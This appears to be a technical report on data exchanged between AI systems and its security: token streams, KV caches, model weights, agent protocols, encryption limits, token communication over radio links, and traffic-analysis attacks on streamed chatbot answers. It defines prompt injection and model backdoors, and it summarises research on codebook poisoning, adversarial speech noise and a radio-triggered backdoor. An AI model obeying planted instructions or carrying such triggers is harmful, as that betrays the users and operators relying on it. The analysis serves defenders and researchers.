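# Token-level, model-level and agent-level communication between AI systems: what is transmitted and what the security risks are

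## What AI systems send one another

Communication between AI systems is the exchange of data between programs that run on machine-learning models. For example, a phone sends a question to a model in a data centre, one server sends another the intermediate results of a calculation, a company downloads a complete model from a public website, or a personal assistant program requests a room from a hotel's booking program. The data may be a few bytes representing part of a word, many gigabytes making up a model, or a request in plain English. The risks depend on what is sent. An eavesdropper on a chat may learn what one person asked, while someone who replaces a download with an altered model can influence every answer that model later gives.

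### Tokens, caches, weights and agents

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each one with a token ID, a whole number that gives the token's place in a fixed list (the model's vocabulary). The IDs are arbitrary, so tokens with consecutive IDs may have nothing in common. The model therefore first looks up an embedding for each ID, which is a vector, often of some thousands of numbers. In a trained model, tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Images and sound can also be converted to token IDs. For an image, an encoder turns each patch into a vector and replaces it with the number of the nearest entry in a learned list.

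Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Semantic to Token Communication*, set out the calculation that follows. A model is a stack of layers, and in each layer it multiplies the vector for every token by three learned tables of numbers, which yields three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how relevant the second token is to the first. The model turns these scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

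$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into shares. After further arithmetic, the result goes to the next layer.

Chatbots usually write one token at a time, and for each new token the model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These never change, because each token draws only on the tokens before it, so the server keeps them in the memory of its graphics processors instead of recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token. *vToken* (2026), a paper on managing this memory, estimates that the cache of an older 13-billion-parameter model exceeds 25 GB for a text of 32,000 tokens.

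A model's weights are the numbers in its embeddings and in the learned tables of all its layers. An "8-billion-parameter model" has eight billion weights. In training, the model is shown examples, and each weight is adjusted slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The gradient is the list of those directions and amounts, with one entry per weight. When several parties train one model together, they send each other model updates, which are either gradients or the resulting changes to the weights.

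An agent is a program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is any function or service that the program can call, such as a web search, a calendar or a payment system. The model writes a request, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the result comes back to the model as more text. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin et al., 2025) gives the example of travel, where a language model alone can write a good itinerary but an agent can also buy the tickets. Much of this communication uses two standards: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to find and call tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which they use to give each other tasks.

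### Three levels

The data that AI systems exchange can be sorted into three kinds. At the token level, systems exchange tokens and the intermediate results a model computes from them, such as embeddings and KV caches. At the model level, they exchange weights and model updates. At the agent level, programs acting on someone's behalf exchange messages, such as tasks, results and requests to use a tool.

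This is one useful sorting, not a standard. Surveys of agent security more often sort by who is talking. Kong and colleagues distinguish traffic between user and agent, between agent and agent, and between agent and environment, where the environment includes tools and data sources. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) separates tools and services from the rest of the environment, and adds boundaries for infrastructure, supply chain and governance. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, cut the subject up differently again, by whether a protocol gets the bytes across, fixes the format of messages, or helps both sides agree on what a message means. (Of the 18 protocols they examined, most did the first two reasonably well and offered little for the third.)

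Classifying communication by speaker helps in deciding whom to trust. It helps less with model files and caches, because the same two companies may exchange either one, and an attacker can do quite different things with each. However, the three levels are connected, because an agent's message becomes tokens when a model reads it, and a single agent-level task can generate a lot of token-level traffic.

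Sending a KV cache is a way of sending a text that a model has already processed. The cache holds one set of entries for each token in a particular text. Given the model's weights, the text determines the cache, apart from small rounding differences, and a different text would produce a different cache with the same weights. The case seems borderline because the cache also resembles part of the model: it consists of internal numbers that nobody can read by eye and that, as a rule, only a model with the same weights can use. Ma and colleagues likewise count cache transfer as token-level traffic, along with two other exchanges inside data centres and between devices and servers: routing tokens to specialised parts of a model on other machines, and schemes in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them.

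### One contract, sent four ways

Suppose that one system has worked through a contract of 5,000 tokens and another system needs the benefit.

The first system can send the token IDs. Two bytes can distinguish 65,536 vocabulary entries, which is enough for some models. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256, so their IDs need 17 bits each, and software normally stores them in four bytes. At two to four bytes per token, the contract takes 10 to 20 kB. The receiver gets the whole text but has to process all of it again. Sending embeddings instead would take far more data. At 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, a common size for a model with 8 billion parameters, the contract comes to 41 MB.

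Or it can send its KV cache, and the receiver can start answering questions almost at once. The size follows from the shape of the model:

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{dimensions} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

A model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 dimensions and 2-byte numbers needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes of cache per token, the figure that *KV-LTM* (2026) lists for Llama-3.1-8B. The first 2 accounts for each key having a matching value. A key-value head is one of several sets of keys and values that a layer computes in parallel, and the dimensions are the length of each vector. The cache for 5,000 tokens is about 655 MB. Each token takes up about 33,000 times as much space in the cache as its four-byte ID.

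The multiplier depends heavily on the model's design, and size alone predicts it poorly. *KV-LTM* gives 327,680 bytes per token for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, so the contract would take 1.6 GB. Qwen3.6-27B is newer and has more than three times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter model, but it needs only 65,536 bytes per token, according to *Minima-KV* (2026). Only 16 of its 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the text, so the contract would take 328 MB. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve that.

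The third option is to train the model on the contract and send the weights. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take 16 GB, however short the contract is, and an update that changes every weight is just as large. This is an odd way to pass on a single document, since a model trained on a contract may still misquote it. It makes more sense when the model has learned from thousands of contracts. For very long texts, the cache can be larger than the weights. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the cache of Llama-3-8B at 16.8 GB for 128,000 tokens, slightly more than the model itself.

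Finally, an agent can send a written summary, which takes about 3 kB for 500 words of English. The receiver gets the first agent's conclusions but can't check them against the original clauses, because the summary doesn't include them.

| Data | Level | Size | Time at 100 Mbit/s | What the receiver has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | token | 10–20 kB | 1–2 ms | the full text, still to read |
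| KV cache | token | 655 MB | 52 s | the text as the model has already processed it |
| Weights | model | 16 GB | 21 min | a changed model |
| Summary | agent | a few kB | under 1 ms | another agent's conclusions |

The times assume a perfect connection at the speed of a good mobile link and ignore delay. Because caches of this size are slow to send at that speed, they are mostly sent within data centres, over links hundreds or thousands of times faster, while token IDs and summaries can be sent anywhere.

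### Measured traffic

Real messages also carry addresses, formatting and repeated context, which together are often larger than the content. The best public figures come from 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks. Its working group SA4 has been measuring AI services on an open testbed to prepare for sixth-generation (6G) networks. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) describes the testbed.

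The number of bytes used to send a token varies widely. In a test where a client turned video into token IDs and sent them in small packets, each token took 2.2 to 2.5 bytes, including packaging. Chat requests took 4.4 to 5.4 bytes per input token. At that rate the contract would need 22 to 27 kB, so token IDs save little. When a service streamed its answer as the model wrote it, each output token took 398 to 440 bytes, because the service sent every small piece of text with its own labels and metadata. Streaming 5,000 tokens that way would take about 2 MB, a hundred times the size of the token IDs. Bouazizi warns that these figures describe particular implementations.

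The figures for agents vary even more. A "turn" here is one task and its response. The byte counts come from captured packets, so they include headers and acknowledgements.

| Exchange | Bytes sent per turn | Bytes received per turn |
|---|---|---|
| One agent giving a task to another (A2A) | 1,931 | 4,084 |
| Personal assistant agent, traffic to the internet | 175,649 | 353,972 |

An assistant's turn thus moved almost ninety times as much data as an A2A exchange. The comparison somewhat favors A2A, because the A2A agents in the test were simple scripts without a language model and ran on one machine, so they show the protocol's overhead with a small payload. The assistant received an instruction of only 144 bytes from the user's side. It moved far more data than that because its requests to a hosted model contained the accumulated conversation, its standing instructions and the descriptions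 of its tools. Private text that enters such a conversation early can therefore cross the network many times before the task is done.

It is less clear whether agents mainly upload or download. Kundu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence*, used the same testbed and found that shopping agents and general-purpose agents send more than they receive. Bouazizi's packet captures show about twice as much traffic downloaded as uploaded. These results need not conflict, because Kundu and colleagues ran different agents and counted the contents of requests and responses, while Bouazizi counted packets. Traffic patterns used to recognise agents are therefore likely to vary with the software and the point on the network where the traffic is observed.

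### What encryption protects and what it leaves open

Security engineers divide security into separate properties. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) defines four of them. Confidentiality means that data stay secret from unintended listeners. Integrity means that data arrive as the sender sent them. Authenticity means that the other party, or the origin of a message, is the one it appears to be. Availability means that legitimate users can use the system when they need it, and an attack on availability is called a denial of service. A message can arrive secret and unaltered but come from the wrong person, so confidentiality and integrity are of little use without authenticity.

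TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, can protect nearly all the traffic described so far. The IETF's notice *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) dates the current text of the standard to July 2026. In an opening handshake, the two sides agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity, usually with a certificate and a digital signature. The sender then splits the data into records and encrypts each one separately. The receiver's check fails if someone has altered, repeated or reordered a record.

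Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* says that TLS provides confidentiality, integrity and authentication, even against an attacker who controls the entire network between the two sides. TLS always authenticates the server but only optionally the client, so a service often also needs passwords or access keys to identify the agent calling it. TLS does not guarantee availability, since anyone who controls a line can cut it. Three other omissions matter more for AI traffic.

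An observer who cannot read TLS-encrypted traffic can still record the size and timing of every packet. Information that leaks through such by-products of a system, rather than through its content, is said to leak through a side channel. Streamed answers are an obvious worry because the service sends text while the model is still producing it, so the timing of the packets partly follows the timing of the tokens. The match is loose because a piece of streamed text held 3.27 tokens on average in the SA4 measurements, and encrypted packets do not directly show where one piece ends and the next begins. TLS lets applications disguise the true length of the data by adding filler bytes, called padding, and even send pure filler during silences. Rescorla notes that this adds traffic and delay, and that an attacker may still be able to estimate the padding from how long the other side takes to process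 a record.

TLS also does not protect data after they arrive. It encrypts data between two endpoints, and the receiving endpoint decrypts them. The server that receives the contract can log it, keep its KV cache in memory shared with other customers' jobs, or pass it to a subcontractor. Rescorla and Korver write that internet security normally assumes that the attacker controls the network but the machines at either end are not compromised, and that protection is extraordinarily difficult when one of them is. This assumption is much harder to justify for chains of agents. A request that passes through four agents typically crosses three separate TLS connections, and both agents in the middle can read everything in it.

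TLS does not protect against a dishonest sender. A valid certificate shows that a file came from a certain server, not that the file is harmless. A downloaded model can arrive unaltered and still contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour activated by a trigger the attacker chose. Text carries a similar risk. Prompt injection is text that a model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. If someone has planted such text in clause 14 of the contract, it will arrive over TLS intact, along with the other clauses.

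## Sending tokens over a radio link

Radio links lose packets because distance, walls and interference corrupt the signal. Mobile networks normally add redundant bits so that the receiver can repair small errors, and they resend a packet when the repair fails. Token communication is a proposal for 6G networks that avoids many of these repeats by having a model at the receiving end guess the missing tokens from those that arrived. *Token Communications* (Qiao, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea under that name. Token communication belongs to a wider field called semantic communication, which tries to deliver the meaning of a message, or enough of it for some task, without reproducing every bit.

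### From tokenizer to guess

The sender first turns its text, picture or sound into token IDs. The sender and receiver need the same codebook, which lists what each ID stands for.

The sender then decides which tokens to send. Ma and colleagues describe ranking them by how much they matter to the task or by how easily the receiver could guess them. The two rankings can conflict, since a word can be central to a sentence and still be easy to guess. In one scheme they review, the sender and receiver have the same gap-filling language model. The sender leaves out the words that model is most certain about and uses the saved transmission power for the others. Another scheme, Ada-TokenCom, sends only the beginning of the sequence, and the receiver's model generates the rest.

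Next, the sender packs the tokens into packets, adds error-correcting bits and a checksum, and transmits them. It can protect some tokens better than others. A scheme called H-TokCom splits each token ID into a prefix for a group of similar tokens and a suffix for the individual token, and transmits the prefix with more power. An error then usually turns a token into a related one. On image captions sent over a poor link, this raised a score for similarity in meaning from 0.206 to 0.279, which is still low on a scale where identical sentences score 1.

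Finally, the receiver marks the positions whose packets failed the checksum, and its model predicts the missing tokens. In Qiao and colleagues' example, one word is missing from "A beach with palm [MASK] and clear blue water", and the model supplies "trees", so the sender doesn't have to resend the packet.

A simulation tested the idea with pictures. Each picture became 256 tokens of 10 bits each, with four tokens to a packet. The sender scattered each packet's tokens across the picture, so that a lost packet left four small holes instead of one larger one. The receiver also got a short label naming the picture's subject, over a separate channel that was assumed to be perfect. When 40% of packets failed, the model reduced the share of wrong tokens from 15% to 3%, and a measure of how well the picture kept its content fell by only 4.2%.

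The paper also reports a 24.4% gain in efficiency when 20% of packets fail. Most of that gain follows from arithmetic. If a share $p$ of packets fails and the sender repeats each one until it arrives, the average number of transmissions per packet is

$$T=\frac{1}{1-p}$$

which is 1.25 for $p = 0.2$. Sending everything once therefore delivers about 25% more picture per transmitted bit, whatever the receiver does about the gaps. The simulation's real finding is that the pictures remained recognisable.

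The gain is in radio capacity more than in speed. By the paper's own estimates, a picture took about 26 ms to send once and 43.7 ms with repeats at 40% loss, so guessing saved some 17 ms. The computation, including the tokenizing, took 19 ms on one chip for edge devices and 35 ms on another. (The estimate counts only time on the air. Waiting for each repeat request would add to the cost of repeats.)

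### When the likely word is wrong

Suppose a sensor in a chemical plant reports "valve 3 is open" and the last word is lost, so the receiver gets "valve 3 is [MASK]". If the valve was closed in 95 of the last 100 reports, the receiver's model will fill in "closed". A model that always does this is right 95% of the time, but it is wrong whenever the lost word is "open", and those reports may be the ones that matter. Accepting only high-confidence guesses doesn't help, because the model assigns "closed" a high probability.

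In *Token Communications (TokCom)*, Fu, Ji and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem with robots, where a plausible guess could turn a negative command into a positive one. The link appears to work normally, and other AI systems may then act on the error. They suggest that the sender could add a "semantic checksum", a small embedding that summarises the intended meaning, for the receiver to compare with its reconstruction. Alternatively, several small models could vote on critical tokens. They tested neither safeguard in their experiment, and both look weak for the valve. Models that vote after seeing the same context will probably make the same guess. The checksum may miss the error because "open" and "closed" occur in such similar sentences that their embeddings may be close together. H-TokCom could have trouble for the same reason, since a damaged suffix might turn one word into the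 other.

*ToDMA* (Qiao, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which many devices transmit at once, using a shared set of signal patterns with one pattern per token. When signals collide, the receiver may identify the tokens but not which device sent each one, so a model assigns them by context. This works when one device is sending a sentence about a cat and another a sentence about books. It may fail for "She likes to read novels" and "He dislikes to read novels", because either pronoun fits either sentence. The same problem would arise if two valves reported at the same moment, because the receiver could detect that one is open and one is closed but not which is which.

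It is safer not to guess such words. The receiver can detect which packets failed, so it can request the valve's status again and still guess the background of a video. *A Token Service Interface for AI-Native RANs* (Zhang, Li and Cheng, 2026) proposes that applications label each set of tokens for the network. A "hard" set, such as a command to a machine, must arrive complete and in order, while a "soft" set is useful even with gaps. In the paper's simulation of a drone sending pictures, a network that could identify the most important patches of a picture needed 27% to 41% less radio capacity to deliver three quarters of the total importance. The scheme depends on accurate labels, but an application could exaggerate the importance of its data to get better service. The paper leaves protection against this as an open problem.

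### The SA4 packet-loss experiment

The 3GPP group SA4 has measured how much packet loss a video question-answering task can tolerate. A client converted video clips into token IDs and sent them to a model, which answered multiple-choice questions about the clips. Bouazizi reports results for two models, Liquid and VILA-U, which each answered 125 questions at every loss rate, five on each of 25 clips. The test used software to drop packets at random on an emulated network, not a radio link.

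| Packets dropped | Liquid, correct answers | VILA-U, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 (50.4%) | 58 (46.4%) |
| Up to 10% | within 3 of the result without loss | within 3 of the result without loss |
| 20% | 54 (43.2%) | 52 (41.6%) |
| 30% | 34 (27.2%) | 25 (20.0%) |

With four choices per question, guessing would give 25%, so at 30% loss the models did about as well as chance.

Packet losses of up to 10% made little difference to accuracy, but the experiment can't show the loss rate at which accuracy starts to fall. With 125 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, and the drops at 20% loss were 7.2 and 4.8 points. The results also don't include repeated runs. The result at 30% loss is harder to interpret because the amount of data that got through fell by 65%, as the client was producing fewer tokens as well as losing packets.

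Real radio links often lose many packets in a row, for example when a vehicle passes behind a building. Bouazizi notes that the experiment did not measure such bursts. Video also tolerates loss better than a one-word valve report does, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing, while the report contains no such repetition.

### Attacks on tokens, codebooks, tokenizers and signals

An attacker who can alter the token stream can replace some IDs with others. Xi and Zhu (2025) simulated this for pictures in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication*. Their attacker knew the codebook and could read and change everything on an error-free digital link. In one version, an image generator edited the intercepted data to match a description such as "a photo of a tiger". The other version needed no generator and adjusted the data step by step until a model that compares pictures with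 captions scored the decoded picture as close to the attacker's caption.

The receiver then decoded convincing tigers, ships or dogs in place of the original subject. The second method worked on all four tokenizers that Xi and Zhu tried, but they give only example pictures, not success rates, so it is unclear how often the attack fails. An attacker with this much access could also replace an ordinary image file. The attack succeeds because the simulated system doesn't check whether the data have changed.

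An attacker who corrupts the codebook can change what a token stream means without altering the stream itself. If the attacker swaps the entries for "open" and "closed" in the receiver's copy, every valve report will arrive intact and pass its checksum, but the receiver will decode it as the opposite. *Secure Digital Semantic Communications* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists poisoned codebooks and unauthorised updates among the threats. It adds that an attacker could block or delay an update so that the two ends use different versions. The paper analyses these threats but reports no experiments. It recommends defences familiar from software updates: authenticating each new codebook, checking the version before decoding, and refusing to return to an older one. These defences require extra coordination between all the devices that share the codebook.

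A third attack alters the speech before it is converted into tokens. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, added a small amount of noise to speech recordings, computed to push the tokenizer's internal representation of the speech away from the original. They shaped the noise so that the louder parts of the speech would hide it. The attacker needs no access to the target system, because noise computed on other speech models often works on the target too.

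Seven speech recognisers that were not used to compute the disturbance had an average word error rate of 2.5% on a set of clean English recordings and about 41% under attack. Individual error rates under attack ranged from 20% to 64%. Random noise of about the same strength raised most of the error rates only slightly. The attack also lowered the average quality score of models that answer questions about audio from 7.58 to 5.48. The recognisers included commercial systems, but the attack ran offline on audio files and took about 22 seconds of computing per second of speech. Playing the altered sound in a room, or attacking a live call, would be harder.

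Encrypting the tokens doesn't stop this attack, because the tokenizer has already encoded the wrong words. On a second set of recordings, one recogniser still had an error rate of about 40% after ordinary noise removal and 22% after the best cleaning method. Zhang and colleagues also trained a more robust tokenizer, ROSETok. On a test of recognising spoken commands, it scored 92.7 on clean speech and 77.9 under attack, while an earlier noise-resistant tokenizer dropped from 96.7 to 35.0. ROSETok's training included examples of this attack, so a new attack designed against it might be more effective.

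In the fourth attack, the attacker adds their own signal to the radio channel. *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) simulates two transmitters that send small pictures at the same time to one receiver, which sorts them into ten categories. During training, the attacker transmits a fixed waveform, the trigger, and the receiver learns to put the second transmitter's pictures into a category the attacker chooses whenever the trigger is present. The attacker can later produce the same effect by transmitting the trigger again. This is a backdoor like one in a tampered model download, except that the trigger arrives by radio.

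The backdoor is hard to notice. Without the trigger, the receiver's average accuracy fell by only 0.07%, and even with it, the receiver assigned the first transmitter's pictures to the chosen category no more often than chance. Besides a radio, the attacker needs some influence over the training data or process, because the training must pair the trigger with the wrong category. If the trigger arrived with a different delay from the one used in training, success fell to near chance, but training with varied delays largely fixed this. At a tenth of the legitimate signal's power, the trigger kept 92% to 95% of its success, as long as the delay stayed within the trained range.

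As a defence, Sagduyu and colleagues trained the receiver on signals that contained other random triggers but were labelled with the correct categories. This reduced the attack's success rate to near chance without reducing accuracy. Again, the defender knew what type of attack to prepare for.

### Are tokens easier to spy on than bits?

Qiao and colleagues say that tokens are more exposed to eavesdropping because they carry meaning, and that an attacker can manipulate them more easily. They report no experiments to support either claim.

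The claim is weak for token IDs sent as an ordinary stream of bits. Anyone with the codebook can read unencrypted IDs, but anyone can read unencrypted text, and encryption hides both equally well. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) concludes that conventional encryption protects semantic data in transit when compression and transmission are separate steps. Chen and colleagues recommend authenticated encryption, which also lets the receiver reject altered packets, as TLS does. That would stop the token swapping that Xi and Zhu simulated.

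Encryption limits how a system can handle lost or damaged tokens. TLS requires every record to arrive in order, so a system that accepts gaps needs a method that protects each packet separately, as internet calls already do. With such a method, one uncorrected bit error means the receiver loses the whole packet. The receiver's model can still fill in the missing tokens, but a scheme that repairs partly damaged tokens won't work because the damaged tokens are lost with the packet.

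The claim is stronger for machines that handle the tokens unencrypted. These include the receiver, and some proposals add others along the route. Qiao and colleagues suggest that routers could run models to find the tokens that are hardest to predict and send those first. Fu and colleagues propose that base stations and roadside units collect draft tokens from nearby vehicles and organise votes on them. Routers and base stations can do this only if they can read the tokens, so each one is another place where someone could spy on the tokens or change them. End-to-end encryption would prevent that, but it would also stop the routers and base stations from doing these tasks.

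The token service interface that Zhang and colleagues propose is a compromise that gives the network labels such as deadline and importance but not the content. Chen and colleagues point out that an observer may still infer what a user is doing from task identifiers, importance marks and codebook versions.

Eavesdropping is a serious concern for systems that send no bit stream. In joint source-channel coding, a neural network converts the features of a picture directly into the strengths of a radio signal. As noise increases, the picture gets gradually worse instead of suddenly failing. Liu and colleagues explain that this also helps an eavesdropper, because the received signal always bears some relation to the picture, so even a bad copy reveals some information. Standard encryption is hard to apply because it works on a fixed set of symbols, and these signals vary continuously.

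One remedy, DeepJSCEC, restricts the signal to a fixed set of values and encrypts those values before sending them. Its security depends on a mathematical problem that no known method solves efficiently. Chen and colleagues discuss another remedy for digital systems, in which the sender adds noise that the intended receiver can cancel. This works only if the receiver has a better signal than the eavesdropper or a secret the eavesdropper lacks.

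ToDMA falls between the two because its tokens come from a fixed set, but it maps each one directly to a shared signal pattern without first converting it to bits. An eavesdropper who knows the patterns and has good reception could, in principle, run the same decoder as the base station. Chen and colleagues suggest researching signal patterns that depend on a secret key.

### How far standards bodies have gone

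3GPP is studying token traffic but has not standardised token communication. Its radio group asked SA4 how AI traffic behaves, including how applications transport tokens. The packet-loss results are part of the answer and appear in a draft technical report, which Bouazizi describes as an evolving study. He also notes that "tokenized traffic" can mean either token IDs or embeddings, so a standard would first have to specify which it covers.

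Release 18 of the 3GPP standards, a 5G release, already lets a network treat a group of packets as a unit and take account of how important the group is and whether it is usable only when complete. According to Zhang and colleagues, however, each data flow can have at most one delay budget and one error rate in each direction. An application that sends video patches and machine commands in the same flow can't set a separate deadline for each. Release 18 also has no equivalent of Zhang and colleagues' forecasts of when a model will produce its next set of tokens.

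Fu and colleagues list what 3GPP, the engineering association IEEE and the UN's telecommunications agency ITU would still need to agree on. Devices from different makers would need common token encoders and decoders, and common rules for compressing and protecting tokens. The standards would also need new measures of success, because counting wrong bits doesn't reveal whether a guessed word reversed the meaning of a message.

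## Reading the topic of an encrypted conversation from its traffic

TLS leaves the size and timing of packets visible, so anyone who can watch a chatbot user's connection, such as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, can record the pattern of an encrypted answer. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to identify conversations about one sensitive topic from these patterns. The classifiers made few mistakes for most of the 28 models tested.

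### Why streaming reveals lengths

The ciphers that TLS normally uses preserve length:

$$\text{size of encrypted record} = \text{size of original data} + C$$

where $C$ is a small constant. Suppose a service answers "You have diabetes" and sends each token as soon as the model has produced it. The tokens "You", " have" and " diabetes" have 3, 5 and 9 characters, because the space before a word usually belongs to its token. If labels and encryption add 100 bytes to each token, the observer sees records of 103, 105 and 109 bytes. Anyone can find out the fixed part by using the service and looking at their own traffic, and subtracting it leaves the lengths. Some services resend the whole answer so far with each new token, in which case the observer subtracts each record's size from the next one's.

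If the service sent the answer in one piece, the observer would learn only that it had 17 characters. Even the three separate lengths fit many sentences, including "She owes everyone". But an answer of several hundred tokens produces a long sequence of lengths that few plausible answers fit.

### The first attack, in 2024

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, tried to reconstruct text from token lengths. This is hard because even a sentence with two unknown nouns, one of four letters and one of five, has nearly 800,000 possible versions. They therefore trained language models to translate sequences of lengths into English, using several hundred thousand GPT-4 answers as examples. They split each sequence into rough sentences at single-character tokens, which are almost always punctuation. One model guessed the opening sentence, and another guessed each later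 sentence using the previous guess as context.

Opening sentences were the easiest to reconstruct because chatbots tend to begin with stock phrases. On 10,000 test answers, the attack reconstructed 29% of the openings almost exactly and, by the researchers' measure, revealed the topic of 55%. For complete answers, the rates were 5% and 38%.

The measure of topic is lenient because it counts any guess with a similarity score above 0.5 as a success. One successful guess replaced "liver function" with "sleep patterns" in a sentence about the harm alcohol does. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user asked about drinking but not which illness worried them. Success rates were also mostly lower on captured traffic than on the test set, at 36% to 38% for ChatGPT's website and 18% for OpenAI's programming interface (API), which sent tokens in pairs.

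Weiss and colleagues recommended adding random padding, sending tokens in larger groups or sending the whole answer at once. Cloudflare, which runs models for other companies' applications, began padding in March 2024. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI padded its chatbot's traffic and, in its API, replaced fixed pairs of tokens with groups of varying size. The varying groups defeated the 2024 attack, which relied on knowing how many tokens each packet held.

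### Whisper Leak

Whisper Leak still works on many services that group tokens because it only detects whether a conversation is about a chosen topic and doesn't reconstruct any text.

The experiment's topic was whether money laundering is legal. McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model and sent each version to every model 100 times. As background, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. For every answer, they recorded the sizes of the encrypted records and the gaps between them. They kept a fifth of the money-laundering questions out of training, so the classifiers had to recognise new wordings.

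They compared three kinds of classifier: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order; and DistilBERT, a small language model that received the sizes and gaps as if they were words. The LSTM often did best, but each of the other two did best on some models.

The score summarises a classifier's precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50%. With the best classifier for each model, the score was above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (In the paper's text those 17 are above 98%, but in its table only 13 are.) The score was 100% for Mistral Large, 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models, and 71% for Amazon's Nova Lite, the lowest.

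Size usually revealed more than timing. On Mistral Large, the LSTM scored 100% from sizes alone and 64% from timing alone. Timing was slightly more informative for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but a new model doesn't remove the leak, which comes mainly from how a service delivers its answers.

The task was easier than real surveillance in one respect, because random Quora questions probably include few about financial crime, so the classifiers rarely had to distinguish money laundering from topics like tax evasion. The experiment also covered only one topic and only conversations with a single question.

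### When the topic is rare

An observer of a whole network would see very few conversations about money laundering. If there are 10,000 others for each one, precision is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r}{r+10{,}000f}$$

where $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the share of other conversations that the classifier flags by mistake. A classifier that catches every target but wrongly flags one other conversation in a thousand would be right only 9% of the time. An observer can do better by flagging only the clearest cases and accepting that most targets will escape.

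McDonald and Bar Or project that this strategy would achieve 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall for 17 models, and would still do so at 50% recall for eight of them.

This projection is based on few conversations. For four models, the precision at 50% recall is 10.5%, which is what the formula gives for one false alarm in about 2,340 conversations, a fifth of the background set. A precision of 100% therefore probably means that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of that size. One false alarm would have reduced the projected precision at 20% recall to 4.5%. Even with no false alarms in 2,340 conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 780, which would put that precision below 2%. The attack may be as precise as projected, but this test is too small to show it. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

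Other results suggest that a determined observer could improve on these classifiers. When the researchers collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, the attack kept improving as they added training data. An observer could also wait until the classifier flags the same user several times.

### NetEcho and whole conversations

NetEcho, published in October 2025, returns to the harder goal of recovering the text, including the user's question. The attacker uses the same application as the victim to build a database of several thousand conversations and their traffic. When the attacker captures the victim's traffic, a program finds the conversations in the database with the most similar traffic. A language model then writes an answer on the subject of those conversations, choosing only words that fit the observed lengths. A second model guesses the question. The attacker sends the guesses to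 the real service, compares the resulting traffic with the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

Zhang and colleagues report success on 95% of conversations on average, but they count a recovery as successful if it is at least 50% similar to the original. That threshold is easy to meet on their medical questions, which followed a fixed format. Before NetEcho had recovered anything, the conversations from the attacker's own database had an average similarity in meaning of 0.94 to the victim's question and 0.86 to the answer.

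The legal questions are a better test because they varied more. With DeepSeek's chatbot, NetEcho raised the letter-by-letter similarity between the recovered and real answers from 0.42 to 0.90, so it recovered much of the wording. With GPT-4o's API, the similarity reached only 0.49. The users' questions were harder to recover than the answers, and the similarity in meaning between the recovered and real questions rose from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58. The attack is therefore a serious threat to answers in a narrow field that the attacker has sampled in advance, but these results are much weaker evidence that someone could read arbitrary chats.

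NetEcho's most useful finding for defenders is that an application built on another company's model can undo the provider's protection against this leak. The application may receive padded or grouped text from the provider, unpack it and send it to the user one token at a time. In a test with ten possible medical topics, a classifier identified the right one in 73% of conversations using traffic from GPT-4o's API, and in 92% using traffic from a chatbot built on a GPT model with a common web framework.

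### How drafting several tokens leaks

Hiding the length of every token still leaves the number of tokens visible. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model or a simpler method drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. The service can send several tokens at once if the draft is right, but only one if the first drafted token is wrong.

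Predictable phrases therefore come in larger groups than surprising ones. Suppose the service pads every token to 1,024 bytes and the model produces one, three, two and one tokens in four successive steps. The observer sees groups of 1,024, 3,072, 2,048 and 1,024 bytes, and can divide by 1,024 to get the counts. The sequence of counts differs between answers but tends to be similar each time someone asks the same question.

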